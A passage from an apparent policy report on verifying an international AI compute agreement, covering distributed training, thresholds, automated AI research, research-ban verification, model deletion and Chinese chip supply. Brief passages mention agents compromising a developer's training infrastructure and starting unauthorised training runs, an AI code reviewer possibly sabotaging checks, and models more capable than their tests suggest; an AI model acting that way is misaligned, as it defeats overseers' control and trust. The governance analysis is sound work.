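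MIRI's draft already forbids the practice, because it treats chips networked to do a job together as one cluster, wherever they are. But violations are hard to prove. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) notes that if inspectors found one small cluster, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

Distributed training also affects declared sites, because a cheater could now, in principle, combine small amounts of unexplained computing at 100 of them into one run. Spreading a run of 10^25 FLOP that widely would make it less efficient, raising the unexplained share of computing at each site from about 0.33% to roughly 0.8%, which would be somewhat easier for inspectors to detect. The sites would also have to exchange updates through cables that inspectors can tap. Distributed training is a greater threat at undeclared clusters, which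 have no taps.

Distributed training may also weaken a safeguard proposed by Scher and Thiergart, which is to keep the links between groups of chips very slow. Rahman estimates that training across small clusters could pass 10^25 FLOP with less than 40 megabits a second at each cluster, about a ten-thousandth of the speed of a modern data-centre link. To prevent such training, the parties would have to make the links far slower than they would to prevent ordinary training, and this might slow legitimate work.

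### The proposed answers and their costs

Rahman rates six possible countermeasures by how well each would work and how much it would burden people who are not training models in secret.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
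| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit on unwatched clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

The newest idea, from MIRI, is that clusters should also have to register if they have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. A chip's memory determines how large a model it can hold, and some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Without the memory limit, a cluster of these chips could stay below the limit on computing power and avoid registration, even if it could hold a much larger model than 16 H100s could.

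A cheater would then have to train a smaller model for too long or split a larger one between sites, and both waste compute. MIRI estimated in April 2026 that the change would nearly double a cheater's costs and require five times as many sites. Rahman's paper in May kept the fivefold figure but estimated the extra cost of a 10^25 FLOP run at roughly 50%. The change would make cheating more expensive without preventing it, and would cost everyone else little because ordinary research workstations and standard eight-chip servers would stay below the limit.

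The parties could also lower the limit on computing power. Barnett treats this as a fallback if the memory limit proves insufficient, because a lower limit would make tracking harder and more intrusive. Halving the limit to eight H100s would double the number of clusters in the example from 40 to 80, before losses. It would also put the standard eight-chip server, which many universities and small companies own, at the limit.

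Network monitoring is probably the weakest way to find training spread over many small sites, even though the sites must exchange data. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so monitors would see only how much data passed and where it went. Each site's traffic could be less than an average American household connection can carry, and a competent operator could disguise its pattern. Barnett also thinks capable adversaries might defeat internet providers' attempts to spot this traffic. Restricting everyone's internet speed would hinder a cheater more, but governments could hardly impose that on the public, and a state could exempt its own secret project.

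Inspections and intelligence work better together, since finding one site may produce evidence that leads to others. Newer training methods keep running when a site disappears, so Rahman recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time. Investigators could also track large hardware purchases. A run at the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25 FLOP) would need about $441 million of hardware, which a private company in a market economy would struggle to conceal but a government can hide in a defence budget.

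### Would a covert operation be found?

MIRI concluded in April that its combined measures make it "highly unlikely" that a cheater could keep a distributed training run secret. It argued that such a run would need "tens of thousands of nodes" and technicians to visit each one, and that some of the technicians would talk.

The later simulations do not support that number. Rahman's cheapest configurations need 34 clusters for 10^25 FLOP and 4,706 for 10^26. With a fivefold increase from the memory limit, a run at the reference deal's threshold would need 170 clusters, not tens of thousands.

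The difference matters because the chance of exposure depends heavily on the number of sites. If each site has a 1% chance of being exposed in a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n sites is exposed that year is 1 − 0.99^n.

| Sites | Chance of exposure in one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 4% |
| 34 | 29% | 50% |
| 170 | 82% | 97% |
| 10,000 | Almost certain | Almost certain |

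The 1% is an illustration. If a company runs the sites and its staff can safely report it to a foreign or domestic authority, the true figure might be much higher, and MIRI's conclusion is plausible. A state could place the clusters on military bases and staff them with vetted personnel, so the figure might be much lower. The sites would also not be independent, since one defector from the central team could reveal them all. That would help inspectors, but the chance of it happening does not depend on the number of sites.

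Rahman is more cautious than the April post. The paper rates whistleblowing as weak against states and accepts that no single tool would defeat a determined state. It argues that the tools together would restore the ability to find covert runs, but gives no probability. The suspected cheaters in the reference deal are states, so "highly unlikely" is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

### Does distributed training defeat thresholds?

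Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, argued in 2024 that AI training might spread over many small sites. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, Ball observed that a rule which applies only above a certain amount of compute at one facility makes it obvious how to avoid it, by dividing the work into smaller pieces. Ball also expected the methods for dividing the work to improve because almost everyone in AI wants them to. Large companies want to pool data centres in different places, universities and start-ups want to share chips, and Chinese developers want to get more from the chips that export controls leave them.

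Ball thought training on millions of personal devices unlikely. Among the unknowns Ball listed were whether training could combine facilities with different owners and whether it could mix types of chip. Covenant-72B has since combined facilities with different owners, and Douillard and colleagues have mixed types of chip, though neither did so at the frontier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a stronger sceptic, Mueller, who regards AI compute as "just distributed computing". In Mueller's view, governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure, which is unrealistic.

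The main reply is that distributed training still needs chips, and more of them than training in a single data centre would. If nearly every chip is in a registry, a cheater has almost no untracked chips to spread across sites. Barnett similarly sees distributed training as more dangerous when hardware is untracked, and adds that a few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power, which makes the first count of chips easier.

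The reply is sound, but it depends on a very complete registry. Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI compute at 15.7 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. The 1,600 chips in the worked example are about 0.01% of that, so a registry that missed one chip in a thousand would omit enough chips for nearly ten such runs. At a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Rahman's cheapest configuration uses about 75,000 chips, or about 0.5% of the stock, which would be much harder to lose track of.

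A state may not need to scatter its chips to hide a run at the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Without distribution losses, 640 H100s in one building could finish the run in a year, and the MIRI researchers who drafted the agreement were unsure whether inspectors would find a cluster of 1,000. Distributed training makes more difference at 10^26 FLOP, where a one-year run in one place would need 6,400 chips, which inspectors would have a better chance of finding.

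## Automated AI research without a discrete training run

If AI systems do most of the work of improving AI systems, progress may come from a very large number of small experiments and a steady series of minor updates, none of which comes near a compute threshold. Even an honest state might then have no single training run to declare, whereas it could declare the run behind a model trained across forty small sites.

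### Progress without a large run

Developers usually try out ideas in small experiments, keep the ones that work and combine them in one large training run, which produces the next model. The reference deal applies its threshold to that final run, although the run uses only a small part of the compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research compute for final training runs in 2024 and the rest for experiments, including training that did not feed into a public product.

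Human researchers can run only a limited number of experiments, because they have to write the code, watch the run and interpret the result. AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, could do this work day and night, in as many copies as the chips allow. If agents used the reference deal's 100,000 H100-equivalents only for experiments of 10^21 FLOP each, they could finish about three million a year at the chips' rated speed, or more than 8,000 a day. Each experiment would use a ten-thousandth of the threshold.

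The model itself could also change in steps. If a developer added 2 × 10^23 FLOP of training to its model every week, each update would use a fiftieth of the 10^25 threshold, but the total would pass it within a year. States could handle this by adding up all the training that went into a model's weights, as Erben and colleagues recommend, and treating the updates as a single run.

That sum would still omit the experiments and the inference that agents use to plan them and write the code, because neither changes the deployed model's weights. If an agent found a way to halve the compute that training needs, the developer would gain as much as from doubling its training run, but the register would show only some extra inference.

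### How much of the research AI systems do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at OpenAI's customer prices.

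These figures measure the agents' running time and cost, which may have little to do with what they achieved. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the 3.1 figure does not show how many researchers the agents could replace. Over the last six months of the data, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the uncertain cases. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute supply had also grown.

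Speeding up one part of research often exposes a limit somewhere else. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people's capacity to review code has become Anthropic's bottleneck. Benchmarks also cover only some of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems reproduced about 20% of the published results in a test called CORE-Bench in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. The test supplies the code and data, so it doesn't test whether a system can choose what to investigate.

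A more direct measure would be the pace of progress. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, happening in one year. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a US policy organisation, note conflicting signs about whether progress is speeding up. The system card Anthropic published for its Mythos 5 model suggests that its models have recently been improving faster, but Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

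METR, a research organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* warns that staff surveys about AI's usefulness are hard to calibrate. The reviewers also think Anthropic's argument overlooks the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI systems automate all of it. Negotiators who waited for full automation before revising a threshold could therefore revise it too late.

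According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), AI agents have automated most of a laboratory's research and engineering when giving up the agents would reduce productivity more than dismissing half of the engineers and researchers. This definition does not depend on hours or lines of code. None of the published figures shows whether a company has passed that point. The paper came out of a workshop of 20 experts, and its contributors include researchers at Fudan University, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so the concern is not only American.

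### Whether the process could sustain itself

Better algorithms produce more capable models, which may in turn find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would lead to self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress accelerates without any increase in human researchers or compute. Their answer uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.

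Let *a* be the effect of existing algorithmic efficiency on the speed of further improvement. It is usually well below 1, because the easy ideas go first. Let *b* be the effect of a model's capability on the speed of improvement, and *c* the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

a + b × c > 1.

If *a* were 0.4, for example, the loop through AI capability would have to contribute more than 0.6 for the total to exceed 1. If the total is below 1, progress slows unless people keep adding researchers or chips.

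The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues calculate from existing data that, for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, each one-point gain on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual effect since coding agents appeared is about 9%. They conclude that the effect is currently too small but is growing, and could cross the threshold in the near future.

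The 9% comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, a kind of evidence METR distrusts. There is also no public data on the amount of inference that laboratories use for their own research.

Crossing the threshold would not guarantee lasting acceleration, because AI may help with only part of the problem. If training has two necessary parts that cost the same, and agents make one of them ten times cheaper, the total cost falls from 2 units to 1.1, so training becomes only about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that part cost nothing, training would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", and also think AI may become much better at optimising algorithms without improving as quickly at other work.

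Self-sustaining acceleration would be especially hard to detect under the reference deal, because it needs no additional chips. An inspector could find the same hardware in every data centre year after year while the models improved faster and faster.

A weaker effect would still matter. If automated research doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would become ninefold, and the hundredfold fall calculated earlier would take 2.1 years instead of 4.2.

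### How much compute a new idea needs

If algorithmic progress requires large experiments, inspectors can limit it by watching large clusters. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested that premise by listing 36 pre-training improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, then estimating how much computation each original paper's experiments used and how fast the hardware was.

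Researchers limited to eight H100s could have made about half of the improvements. Researchers limited to around 10^21 FLOP, the training compute of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, could also have made about half. Eight H100s can do that much computation in about a day and a half at rated speed. The experiments behind the transformer took only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could do in eleven hours.

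The experiments for nine of the 36 used negligible computation. Some of these nine made an existing calculation run faster without changing its result, so researchers could show that they worked without training whole models. But the tests could still need a lot of hardware. Those for ZeRO, a method for training large models across many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

MIRI's draft agreement would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents undeclared, so much of this work could have gone unseen. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

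The study probably understates how much compute research takes. It counts only published experiments, so it leaves out failed attempts and much of the later testing at larger scale. It also omits post-training and the secret methods of closed laboratories. On the other hand, the researchers had plenty of compute, and others might have reached the same results with less.

The strongest reason is that some ideas work only at small scale. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an interview in which Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer of Google describe promising ideas that fail in larger experiments. Small experiments can also understate an idea's value. The transformer's advantage over older designs, for example, grew with the size of the run. A researcher with eight chips could therefore discard a good idea or keep a bad one.

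AI research may also increasingly need large experiments. Among improvements that needed significant computation, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett projects that by 2028 the median improvement will take 10^24 FLOP and a cluster of about 1,000 H100s. An experiment of that size would reach the cap in MIRI's draft and need a declared facility. But part of this growth may have come from researchers simply using the chips they had.

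The dispute is over whether better researchers can make up for fewer experiments. If AI systems could predict well which ideas would work, they could skip most of the testing, and a small hidden cluster might be enough. If thinking and testing have to grow together, adding agents will mostly lengthen the queue for the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure this from changes in the prices of labour and compute was inconclusive. OpenAI describes compute as a limit on progress that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

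Most likely, a secret group could invent methods on a few chips but would need many more to find out which ones work at full size. Inspectors would then have their best chance of detecting the group during that testing.

### Checking a ban on research

MIRI's draft would restrict research directly, and Scher, its lead author, has catalogued 28 mechanisms that might help states verify such a ban. The catalogue leaves open which research to forbid. It sorts the mechanisms into four groups and orders each group by an informal judgement of benefits and drawbacks.

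Eight mechanisms address secret projects. They include whistleblower programmes, intelligence gathering, interviews, short-notice searches, sting operations and lie detectors. Scher's model for whistleblowing is the US securities regulator's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable, so a result could at most prompt further investigation.

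Twelve apply to organisations that declare themselves, such as today's leading developers. Inspectors could work permanently inside the company, monitor work devices, require researchers to register plans in advance and review results before publication. They could also test models for capability gains that the declared research does not explain.

Five mechanisms would check what declared chips are doing. Inspectors could look for forbidden experiments, monitor inference, review training code and data, or allow only approved models to run. The last three are meant to stop the spread of dangerous knowledge and of models that can do AI research. Scher accepts that these three are not verification in the usual sense, but includes them because they would give states more confidence that others are complying.

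#### AI-assisted code review

In Scher's proposal, an AI system would screen all production and research code at high-risk organisations, and perhaps their experiment logs and documents. It would report only findings relevant to compliance, such as that a program contains a new training method, so human inspectors would not have to read the code.

1. The two sides agree on a list of permitted methods and on the model that will do the reviewing.
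2. The developer submits each program to the reviewer before running it.
3. The reviewer compares the program with the list. It signs the program if it finds nothing new and otherwise sends the inspectors a short explanation.
4. Inspectors investigate the flagged programs.
5. The chips run only signed programs, and inspectors rerun a sample of the work to confirm that the signed code is what the chips actually ran.

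The fifth step depends on the attestation and recomputation tools described earlier. Without this step, a developer could submit harmless code and run something else. Scher says that one of the main difficulties is proving that the review happens every time.

The other is the reviewer, which has to be skilled, hard to trick and free of any tendency to sabotage the check. A model that understands AI research well enough to recognise a disguised new method can probably do some of that research itself, so the inspectors' tool might be the kind of model the agreement restricts. Many reviews would not necessarily make up for a weak reviewer. If it misses one violation in ten at random, it will almost certainly catch a project with twenty forbidden programs. But a disguise that fools the reviewer once will probably fool it again, so a project could use the same disguise to get all twenty past it.

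Even a reliable reviewer would create work for human inspectors. If a developer's agents wrote 10,000 programs a day and the reviewer wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have to investigate ten false alarms a day.

#### Restricting chips to approved models

States could instead stop chips from running models capable of forbidden research. They could ban particular models, allow all models below a certain size, or permit only the models on an approved list. Scher leans towards the approved list, because testers cannot show that an unfamiliar model lacks a dangerous ability.

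To get onto the list, a model would have to be poor at AI research or reliably refuse to do it. Developers could filter research material out of the training data, try to remove the knowledge afterwards, or train the model to refuse. All of these methods are still easy to defeat. For new models, Scher suggests that an agreement might limit code to 5% of the training data and require low scores on tests of AI research. This rule would probably also exclude many coding assistants that companies now use.

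The chips would then have to prove which model they were running. Inspectors could check this as they would in the earlier example of a data centre serving an approved model. Chip-based enforcement is harder, partly because manufacturers and developers keep their hardware and software secret. The nearest precedent is technology meant to stop people copying films and music, which Scher says has a poor record.

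An approved model could also take part in forbidden research if it were more capable than its tests suggested. Inspectors would therefore want to screen its inputs and outputs too, although users could disguise the work. Neither the list nor the screening would cover undeclared clusters.

#### What survives when AI systems do the research

Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people do work that matters to frontier AI. As long as research depends on them, governments can interview them and watch where they go, and a secret project has to recruit some of them. Once AI systems can do the research, a secret project needs mainly chips and a capable model, so few people could report a violation.

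Automation makes some other checks easier. AI agents leave detailed logs, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the agents' work could be easier to audit than equivalent human work. Closely monitoring software also raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring employees.

| Group in Scher's catalogue | While people do the research | Once AI systems do it |
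|---|---|---|
| Secret projects (8) | Staff can report violations, and recruitment leaves traces | Weaker, because inspectors must find the chips |
| Declared organisations (12) | Interviews, auditors and records cover the staff | Automated review of code and logs still works; employees' statements count for less |
| Use of declared chips (5) | Supplements checks on researchers | Becomes the main check, but only on declared chips |
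| Preventing spread (3) | Delays others who lack the methods or models | Little help against anyone who already has a capable model |

Reviewing training code on declared clusters should still work well when AI agents do the research, because the review does not depend on whether a person or an agent invented a method. If secret researchers needed a large declared cluster to use their discovery, inspectors could spot it there. The check fails if the secret project has enough chips of its own, and algorithmic progress keeps reducing the number it needs.

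### What inspectors could measure instead

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of research automation, ranging from tests of AI systems to lists of what agents may do without human approval. The most useful for the reference deal is probably how a developer divides its compute among training, experiments, internal inference and serving customers. If agents take over the research, internal inference should grow relative to customer use, so comparing the two helps distinguish automation from the company's ordinary growth.

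Here is how an invented developer's chip-hours might change in a year.

| Use of compute | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 40% | 35% |
| Experiments | 40% | 30% |
| Internal inference | 5% | 30% |
| Final training runs | 15% | 5% |

Internal inference, once an eighth of customer use, rises to almost match it. Under a cap on training runs, this change would look like an improvement because the developer's final runs have shrunk. Inspectors who saw how all the compute was divided would have reason to ask what the agents were doing.

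Another measure is the capital share, which is the percentage of research spending that goes on compute:

capital share = compute cost / total research spending × 100.

If a developer spent $5 billion on compute and $2 billion on everything else, compute would be 71% of its spending. If compute spending then rose to $12 billion and other spending stayed the same, that share would reach 86%. The increase might mean that agents were replacing people, but larger training runs or higher chip prices would have the same effect, so interpreting it requires a breakdown of the compute spending.

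Chan and colleagues rate both measures as fairly easy to collect because developers already track their compute closely. The breakdown is commercially sensitive because it reveals a company's resources and how productively it uses them. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals, though a rival state would want more detail than those totals.

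Most of the measures also show automation only after it has happened. A laboratory could automate nearly everything while progress remained limited by one human task, such as choosing the direction of research. When AI took over that task too, progress could speed up sharply, but the figures would barely change. Companies may also understate automation if they fear government intervention, and a state bound by a treaty would have a stronger motive to do so.

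Inspectors could check parts of the breakdown with the tools they would already have. Answers to customers leave the data centre, while much of what research agents write stays inside it, so taps could show whether the claimed customer traffic exists. Rerunning a sample of that traffic would confirm that it was genuine. The state could evade this by running its research agents through the same public service its customers use. Inspectors would then need to know who the customers were or what they were asking.

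There is some evidence that a rule covering only part of a developer's work can shift chips to the rest. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI tightened security around its model Astra because of its possible cyber capabilities. In the following week, chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall, which implies that total allocation dropped by only about 2%. A treaty that capped large training runs could similarly move chips into experiments that the cap does not cover, on a much larger scale.

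A declaration also depends on the developer knowing what its own chips are doing. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down part of its training infrastructure after discovering that its agents had compromised it. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues recommended that developers install tools to detect agents misusing compute, for example by starting unauthorised training runs. Under the reference deal, such a run would make a state's declaration false even if every official had acted honestly.

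More data may not settle how close the danger is. *When AI Builds AI*, a 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on a workshop of experts who disagreed about whether AI progress would accelerate or level off. They disagreed partly because they made different assumptions about how AI research works, so new evidence might not change either side's mind. CSET still recommends collecting more data, since what the public knows depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

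### Deleting a model that can do research

Suppose the parties reach a deal after one of them has trained a model that can automate AI research. That party might agree to delete the model, but it could not prove that it had done so. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett describes verified deletion of model weights as an unsolved problem.

The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers also make many copies during ordinary training, because they load the weights onto many chips and save intermediate versions. Tamper-proof logs of the training would help, but somebody might still reconstruct the weights from the physical signals that the chips give off. The developer is best placed to try this, since it controls the building and the machines.

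The memory wipe described earlier would not solve the problem, because it covers only the machines that inspectors test. To prove deletion, inspectors would have to show that no copy exists anywhere, even on a disk that was never connected to the cluster.

States would therefore have to prevent the use of a model that they could not prove was gone. This is much harder than restricting training, because running a model takes few chips. Barnett argues that governments would have to monitor inference at the developer and extend controls to every cluster big enough to run the model. MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would probably be too high to cover all of these clusters, and copies might have leaked before the monitoring began.

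Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains such a model, but warns that nobody knows how to recognise that point in advance. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A hardware verification mechanism begun in December 2026 would reach production at scale about nine months after OpenAI's target date, on the UN Scientific Advisory Board's most optimistic estimate.

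## New chips and supply chains outside Western control

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's estimate is for mechanisms inside chips, which a party can rely on only if it trusts the people who designed and made the chip. Most published designs start from the chips of Nvidia, an American company that relies on TSMC's factories in Taiwan. China now produces its own AI chips, and some American cloud companies design their own, so the reference deal would have to cover hardware that few tool designers have worked with.

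### What the designs assume about the chip

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes functions that engineers could build into AI hardware. Chips could report their location and the training they did, prove how many of them were working together, or run only with a licence. An inspector who relies on these functions has to accept several things without proof.

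The manufacturer typically writes a private key into a protected part of the chip and issues a certificate for it. Inspectors accept a statement signed with the key if the certificate is genuine. But a manufacturer that kept a copy of the key, or certified a key that belonged to no chip, could sign any statement on an ordinary computer. Security experts whom Baker and colleagues interviewed often said that a separate module used only for security would be safer, but Nvidia's chips use a processor with broader duties.

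The inspector also has to trust the firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip. Secure boot checks only that the holder of the right key approved the firmware. If that holder is the inspected state's own chip company, it could approve a version that leaves forbidden work out of the log. The chip's physical layout also has to match the published design, with no hidden circuits. Checking this means comparing a scan of the finished chip with its design files, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

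Verification also requires that the chips come from few enough factories to monitor. O'Gara and colleagues point out that Nvidia dominates chip design, TSMC dominates manufacturing, and the Dutch company ASML is among the few makers of the machines that chip factories need. These companies are mainly in countries allied with the United States. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so rules about them would barely affect the rest of the industry.

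Washington has the advantage with Nvidia chips because American officials can question the company's engineers and put pressure on allied governments, while Beijing has to take the chips on trust. With Chinese chips, Beijing has the inside access and Washington has to rely on trust.

### China's chips in late 2026

Huawei makes the leading Chinese AI chips, the Ascend family. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and expects its chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. It also estimates that one of Huawei's data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

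Huawei's position inside China is stronger. Its head, Eric Xu, claims that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's there but admits that Huawei cannot meet demand, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, a Russian report from October. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to the business site Inc. Russia, and Huawei has raised that chip's price by 60%, citing a component shortage. But DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train their models on Nvidia chips and use Chinese ones mainly for inference. For now, tools designed for Nvidia hardware would therefore fit much of the training in China.

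Inspectors would have trouble even converting Huawei's Ascend chips into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts the Ascend 950 at roughly half an H100, while Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places one version of it, the 950PR, between the H100 and the more capable H200. Number formats probably explain part of the difference. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Epoch AI compares chips by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers. The best-known claim for the 950PR is that it is 2.8 times as fast as Nvidia's weaker H20, but that comparison uses 4-bit numbers, which the H20 does not handle natively.

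If China declared 100,000 of these chips, they would count as 50,000 H100-equivalents on the first estimate and more than 100,000 on the second. At rated speed, the difference is at least 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP a year, enough for more than 150 training runs at the reference deal's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The parties would need to agree on a conversion rate, probably from joint measurements, before chip counts were of much use.

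The factories that make Huawei's Ascend processors are probably no longer the main limit on output. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast in 2025 that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could process 60,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month on its advanced lines in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SemiAnalysis estimated that making millions of Ascend processors would take at most 20,000 wafers a month. Huawei is also building its own factories.

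The main limit on China's production of AI chips is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to a processor quickly enough for training. The United States banned its export to China in December 2024, and Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer can yet produce it in volume. At CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, only 20 to 30% of the most advanced stacks are usable, compared with about 70% at its South Korean rival SK hynix. CXMT expects limited production by the end of 2026 and an expansion in 2027. Huawei designs its own high-bandwidth memory and already sells a product with 112 gigabytes of it, but does not say who makes it.

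This shortage could help inspectors. Ascend training chips need high-bandwidth memory, so inspectors could check the declared number of processors by counting memory stacks. The check would fail if Huawei had a supplier that inspectors did not know about, and outsiders cannot currently identify its existing supplier.

### What a design made for Nvidia chips would need in China

Most of the tools could work on Ascend chips after changes, though some of the changes are political.

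| Part of the design | With Nvidia chips | With Ascend chips |
|---|---|---|
| Signing keys | Nvidia issues the certificates | Huawei would issue them, so the United States would want to watch the keys being created |
| Firmware | Nvidia approves it | Both sides would need to read it and agree on an approved version |
| Detecting training from power use | Researchers have trained classifiers on Nvidia chips | Researchers would need new recordings of known work |
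| Network taps | Designed around the cables in Nvidia clusters | Taps would have to read UnifiedBus, Huawei's own system for linking chips |
| Recomputation | Inspectors can buy the same chips | Inspectors would have to rely on chips that the inspected state made |

Baker and colleagues suggest several ways around the difficulty with recomputation. The inspected state could convert its program to run on the inspectors' own hardware, though it would then have to show that the two versions do the same work. Inspectors could use physical measurements to estimate how the chip should behave, then look for deviations. They could also simulate the chip in software, but one expert estimated that this would require around 10,000 times the original computation. At that rate, a similar chip would need nearly three hours to check one second of one chip's work.

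Huawei releases a new chip generation every year, which is a bigger problem for features inside the chip. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that the Ascend 960 is due in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, followed by the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. Even on the UN Scientific Advisory Board's most optimistic estimate, the first Ascend to carry a new hardware mechanism would probably be the 980, if Huawei agreed to include it.

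### Cloud companies' own chips and chips for inference

Nvidia's share of the hardware is also under pressure in the United States. Broadcom, which works with Google on its TPU chips, shipped TPUs with as much computing power as two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI. That is about an eighth of the world's stock of AI computing power in late 2025.

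A company that designs chips for its own data centres may never sell them, so inspectors might find no invoice or export licence to check and would have to count the chips at the factory. But a chip with a single owner is easier to trace than one that passes through dealers. O'Gara and colleagues warn that verification mechanisms need to adapt to many chip designs and ways of connecting chips. An agreement that specified Nvidia's security features would already exclude a large and growing part of American computing power.

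Some manufacturers make chips mainly for inference. Tom's Hardware notes that these can use LPDDR5X, a type of memory common in phones, instead of high-bandwidth memory. MIRI's proposed memory limit counts only high-bandwidth memory, so a cluster of inference chips using LPDDR5X could stay under it at any size. The separate limit on computing power would still apply.

Chips that could not train at all would help with a rule about pre-training, but they would not solve the problem of telling training from inference. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating attempts, which is inference, and research agents also run on inference, so a state could use these chips for most of the work that improves a model. FLOP ratings are also a poor measure of inference hardware. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index that compares such hardware by its memory and the links between chips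 as well as by its speed.

Wafer-scale chips pose a different problem. The American company Cerebras makes each processor from a whole wafer instead of cutting it into separate chips, so traffic that would normally cross cables between chips stays inside the silicon, where a tap can't reach it. Inspectors would still see data entering and leaving the machine, so they could rerun a sample of declared work, but they would need the same kind of machine or a program converted to run on other hardware. Counting the machines is comparatively easy because there are few of them and one main manufacturer.

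### Capable chips from older factories

The fourth assumption would weaken further if a state could make good AI chips without the most advanced factories. So far, Huawei has linked large numbers of weaker chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 processors and delivers about 3 × 10^17 operations a second, roughly as many as 300 H100s. It uses nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's comparable systems, which would make an installation harder to hide. Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 systems of closely linked Ascend 910C chips by September 2026, according to City News Service. If each had 384 processors, they would contain at least 384,000 processors in total.

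Other approaches change the chip itself. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, describes Chinese work on stacking chips and on computing-in-memory, which does arithmetic where the data are stored. Tom's Hardware mentions a company that bonds ordinary memory straight onto the processor, so it needs no high-bandwidth memory. CXMT says it has shrunk some features of its memory chips to about 12 nanometres without extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique used to make the most advanced chips. These are improvements, but neither report describes a training chip made in these ways that matches Nvidia's current ones.

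A more radical possibility is a new method of making AI chips that needs no giant factories. Barnett thinks this is unlikely in the near term because new semiconductor processes have historically taken decades to mature.

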